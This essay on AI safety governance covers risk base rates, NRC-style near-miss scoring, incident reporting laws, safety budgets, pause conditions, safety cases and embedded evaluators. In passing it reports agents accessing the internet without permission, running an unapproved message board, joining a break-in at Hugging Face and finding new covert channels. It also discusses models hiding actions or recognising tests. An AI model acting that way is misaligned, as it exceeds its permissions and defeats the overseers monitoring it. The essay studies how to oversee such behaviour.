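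METR has designed a review that assesses each AI company as a whole, so METR can repeat it periodically whether or not anyone has released a model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI.

These reviews have dates but no published base rate, and their rules for changing an estimate are incomplete. For example, when OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents its justification and foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This should help the company notice when to raise its estimate, but it does not restrict the reasons for lowering one.

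A company usually also decides for itself when the evidence has met its own rule, and a threshold written years in advance doesn't help if the people applying it recognise the evidence too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

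The base rate may also be wrong. Herring criticised Spain's bank provisions for relying on a single lending cycle, and AI has not yet been through a comparable cycle. Erev's experiment suggests that a written number will not keep people cautious by itself, so the estimate has to be tied to a decision, such as setting a budget or permitting a training run to start.

### Scoring near misses

In years without a disaster, near misses can provide evidence to keep risk estimates accurate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has scored them since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The score is the probability that an event would have led to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt.

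The NRC uses two versions of the formula. For an event such as a loss of outside power, the score is

P(core damage, given the event and whatever equipment had failed)

For a fault that someone discovers after it has been there for a while, it is

P(core damage in that period with the fault) − P(core damage in that period without it)

Analysts calculate these scores with a computer model of the plant. They mark the broken equipment as failed, give everything else its usual failure rate, and work out how likely the remaining defences were to fail too. Suppose a reactor loses outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair. If the other generator fails to start 5% of the time, and a last emergency pump fails 2% of the time, the score is 5% × 2%, or one in 1,000. With both generators available, it would have been one in 20,000. Neither case ended in an accident, but the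 first was 20 times as likely to.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its estimated probability of leading to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that probability is at least one in 1,000. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had corroded a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC estimated that the plant's condition over the previous year carried about a six in 1,000 chance of core damage. If the reactor's normal risk of core damage was one in 20,000 a year, its risk that year was about 120 times normal.

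Because the scores are probabilities, a regulator can add them up to estimate the expected number of accidents. Ten events that each score 1% add up to 0.1 expected accidents. The total is rough, but it gives people a measure of the danger even in a year when nothing has gone badly wrong.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how scoring early signs of trouble could help with AI. In May, weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff saw an agent use the internet without permission and take part in an unapproved message board. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10% chance that agents would use such access against another company, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop them in time. The score for a break-in would then be 5%. A rule that suspended any test scoring over 1% would have stopped the test in May, even if both probabilities were halved. The leaders who handled the July outage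 could also have learned of the May sighting from a shared register of scores.

No AI developer or regulator appears to publish scores like these. The NRC has decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI monitor. Multiplying failure rates also assumes that the defences fail independently. That assumption is weaker for AI agents than for pumps and generators, because agents look for gaps in the defences. When OpenAI rebuilt the internal service its agents had misused, the agents soon found another way to leave each other messages.

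Who does the scoring also matters. The NRC's staff score events at plants they don't own, whereas an AI company that scored its own near misses would have to suspend its own work if a score was too high. But independence did not make the NRC quick or strict. It had allowed Davis-Besse's owner to delay for about six weeks the inspection that revealed the hole, and it did not publish its preliminary score until September 2004, two and a half years after the discovery.

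### What developers have to report

A regulator can score only the events it hears about. The EU and California already require AI developers to report some incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027.

| Place | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|
| EU | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
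| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines come from a code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. TensorFeed notes that California places the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

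These laws mainly cover incidents that cause harm, so they are likely to leave out most near misses. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped its test environment and did nothing else might not qualify.

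Each company also makes the first judgement about its own incidents. Under its incident plan, OpenAI decides whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and then whether any law requires a report. Staff who had stopped expecting trouble would probably report fewer incidents, and a regulator would take the decline as a sign that safety had improved.

OpenAI has asked for broader duties. Writing as the company's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a developer should have to notify another organisation promptly if the developer's models break through its security during development or testing. OpenAI was also working on its own framework for reporting serious cases of misaligned behaviour. A duty to tell the victim is harder to avoid than a duty to report a "critical" incident because it depends less on how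 worried the developer is, but it wouldn't cover a near miss that had no victim.

### A minimum level of safety work

A company can also set minimum levels of safety staffing and testing that apply however low its current risk estimate falls. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme works this way.

The best-known attempt in AI was OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The company disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share. The promise failed during a period that was quiet by the standards of 2026, which fits disaster myopia. But other teams also wanted the computing power, so competition inside the company is an equally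 plausible explanation.

The monitoring rules that OpenAI adopted in August 2026 are closer to a fixed minimum. They cover reinforcement learning and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because that threshold depends on capability, it doesn't loosen as time passes since the last accident. According to Lehane, Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before it could be used more widely inside the company.

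Suppose the right amount to spend on safety is $10 million a year for each percentage point of risk. If the true risk of a disaster is 10% a year, a developer should spend $100 million. But one developer sets its budget using the estimate of the assessor with the short memory, which starts at 35% after a disaster and drops to 1.5% over nine quiet years. A second developer uses the same estimate, but its board requires the budget to stay within 25% of the $100 million justified by the long-run rate. Its spending therefore has a floor of $75 million and a ceiling of $125 million.

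| Years since the disaster | Estimate | Budget that follows the estimate | Budget with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | $350 million | $125 million |
| 2 | 17.5% | $175 million | $125 million |
| 4 | 8.8% | $88 million | $88 million |
| 6 | 4.4% | $44 million | $75 million |
| 9 | 1.5% | $15 million | $75 million |

From year 0 through year 9, the first developer spends about $1.16 billion and the second about $960 million. The first spends 20% more in total but less than half as much in the last five years. It also has to hire a large safety team in a rush and then cut its budget by 96%. Experts who leave when budgets are low take their knowledge with them, as NASA found with the Shuttle.

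A floor fails if it is set on the wrong measure. An AI company could meet a minimum number of staff with a safety team that, like NASA's safety office, has no authority over the work it checks. A minimum in dollars matters less as the company grows, whereas monitoring grows with the activity it covers. Managers may also treat the minimum as a target, as the second developer does in its last five years, when it spends $25 million a year too little.

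### When the danger changes

The example assumes that the true risk stays at 10%. Suppose that after nine quiet years, each developer releases a new model that doubles the risk to 20%. Each should now spend $200 million a year, but the first is spending $15 million and the second $75 million, so both are spending far too little.

The second developer also can never catch up, because its limits keep its budget from exceeding $125 million. At the new rate, disasters will come about every five years, and the first developer's estimate will swing between roughly 7% and 42%, with an average of 20%. Its budget will be wrong in most years but right on average. If a hazard is changing as fast as AI may be, a steady budget can do more damage than one that swings widely.

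Assessors should therefore keep the rule for updating the long-run rate fixed, and change the rate whenever the rule requires it. The second developer could have a rule that its assessors review the rate for every new model. Before the release, they think it equally likely that the model doubles the risk or leaves it unchanged, so they raise the rate to 15%. The limits on the budget rise with it, to about $113 million and $188 million.

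Near misses then provide evidence much faster than disasters do. Suppose the old model produced five near misses a quarter and the new one produces ten in its first three months. If near misses rise in proportion to the risk, ten are about seven times as likely if the risk has doubled as if it hasn't. The probability that it has doubled rises from 50% to 87%, and the estimated long-run rate rises to 18.7%. The lower limit is now $140 million, almost twice what the company was spending three months earlier. The chance of a disaster in those three months was only about 5%, so a developer that waited for one would probably still be cutting its budget.

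| | Just before release | At release | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right budget | $100 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Budget that follows the short-memory estimate | $15 million | $15 million | $14 million |
| Budget with fixed limits | $75 million | $75 million | $75 million |
| Lowest budget allowed under the updating rule | $75 million | $113 million | $140 million |

The rule's weak point is its assumption that near misses and disasters rise together. Better monitoring would find more near misses even if the danger hadn't changed. A model that had become good at hiding its actions could produce fewer visible near misses while being more dangerous. The rule has to include a way to allow for both, which takes judgement, and the mood of the moment can influence that judgement.

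The rule itself will also need to change eventually. A company could decide on changes only on set dates and apply them from the following year, so that nobody can rewrite the rule during a launch or in the week after an accident. This schedule would need a time-limited exception for emergencies.

### Ending a pause

Emergency measures can stay in place long after they are useful, or disappear as soon as people stop paying attention. An expiry date forces somebody to decide whether to keep them, though Romano and Coffee disagreed about whether crisis laws should have one.

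Whether a safety measure should continue or expire by default depends on who would push to change it. A company that pauses a training run faces daily pressure from competitors and customers to restart, so the pause should continue until the company shows that it has met certain conditions. Nobody pushes as hard to remove an extra layer of paperwork, so that requirement should lapse after a year or so unless someone can explain what it achieves.

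In August 2026, OpenAI set both clear and vague conditions for ending a pause. Work on its Astra model could resume, one job at a time, once it met new security requirements, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new systems first. That was sensible, because pausing safety research too would have delayed the solution. OpenAI's largest training run had to wait until smaller runs had provided "more evidence of alignment". The company did not say how much evidence would be enough, so when it restarted the run ten days later, outsiders could not check whether the evidence had met a standard or the company had simply decided to stop waiting.

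One checkable condition might be that the model never tries to leave its environment in 30,000 varied test runs. By the rule of three, this would put the rate of such attempts below about one in 10,000 under similar conditions. Anthropic reviewed several times as many runs in the summer of 2026, so a test of this size is feasible. But a company could meet the condition by training the model on similar tests, and a model that recognised the tests could behave well only during them.

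A safety case can combine several conditions into one argument. It starts with a claim, such as "this training run is safe to continue", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI systems are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. In November, OpenAI engaged outside assessors partly to complement this work. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

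1. Training did not give models a reason to undermine their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke them into trying.
3. They have not tried while staff were using them.
4. If they did plan something of the kind, their reasoning would be detectable.

The claims depend on one another. If the fourth is false, the absence of any known attempts is poor evidence for the third, since a model might have tried without anyone noticing. Setting out the argument this way makes it easier to see that the company should test the fourth claim first.

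Safety cases are routine in other industries, but they can fail because of the complacency they are meant to prevent. In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They had treated the work as paperwork and left many of the hazards unresolved.

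OpenAI's leaders decide whether a safety argument is good enough, and they are also responsible for OpenAI's products. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision. The leaders can also change the conditions, as Anthropic's leaders did when they dropped that company's promise to pause.

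### Outside assessors

Outsiders can help with every other method by checking the base rate, scoring near misses and judging whether a company has met its conditions for restarting. They don't lose money when a launch is late. Until recently, most tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development.

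The investigation after the break-in was also limited. Jackson and Ford report that three researchers had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it all, although Sol had taken part in the break-in. They never got access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they could see.

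Anthropic was the first of the two companies to let assessors work inside it for longer. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to the examiners whom supervisors place inside large banks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

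According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the first results, which appeared on November 5, included METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. It had put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into the work over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and accepted no payment. A finding like this helps keep a risk estimate up to date because it suggests that old evidence is losing its value faster than before.

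METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. This is far better than silence, but the public now has to trust METR on matters where it previously had to trust Anthropic.

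OpenAI followed with four organisations, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
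| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. If it found a problem in a model like the one behind most of the July break-in, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not the public.

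Apollo's team has a similar difficulty with what OpenAI employees tell them. The team can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

Critics say this is much less than the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. The teams may speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, that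 no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but agreed that the arrangements did not fulfil Altman's promise.

The restriction on internal messages could matter a great deal, because evidence of a gap between teams, like the one before the break-in, is more likely to be in employees' conversations than in a model's test results.

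Both companies made their promises in September, when public fear of AI was at its height, and they can end the arrangements whenever they like. Transluce's pilot should finish in January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment early that year, but they haven't settled the details. If there are no further serious incidents by then, their decision on whether to go ahead will be one of the first signs of whether the companies stay open during quiet periods.

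A law could take that decision away from them. In 2026, California's legislature sent the governor two bills, one to designate qualified independent assessors and another to set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI supported both, although Lehane wrote that the company would prefer Congress to require assessments nationally.

Legal powers don't guarantee that outsiders will stay alert. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every US nuclear plant, and the owners can't send them away or edit their reports. The Davis-Besse plant had such inspectors throughout the years when acid was eating through its reactor lid.
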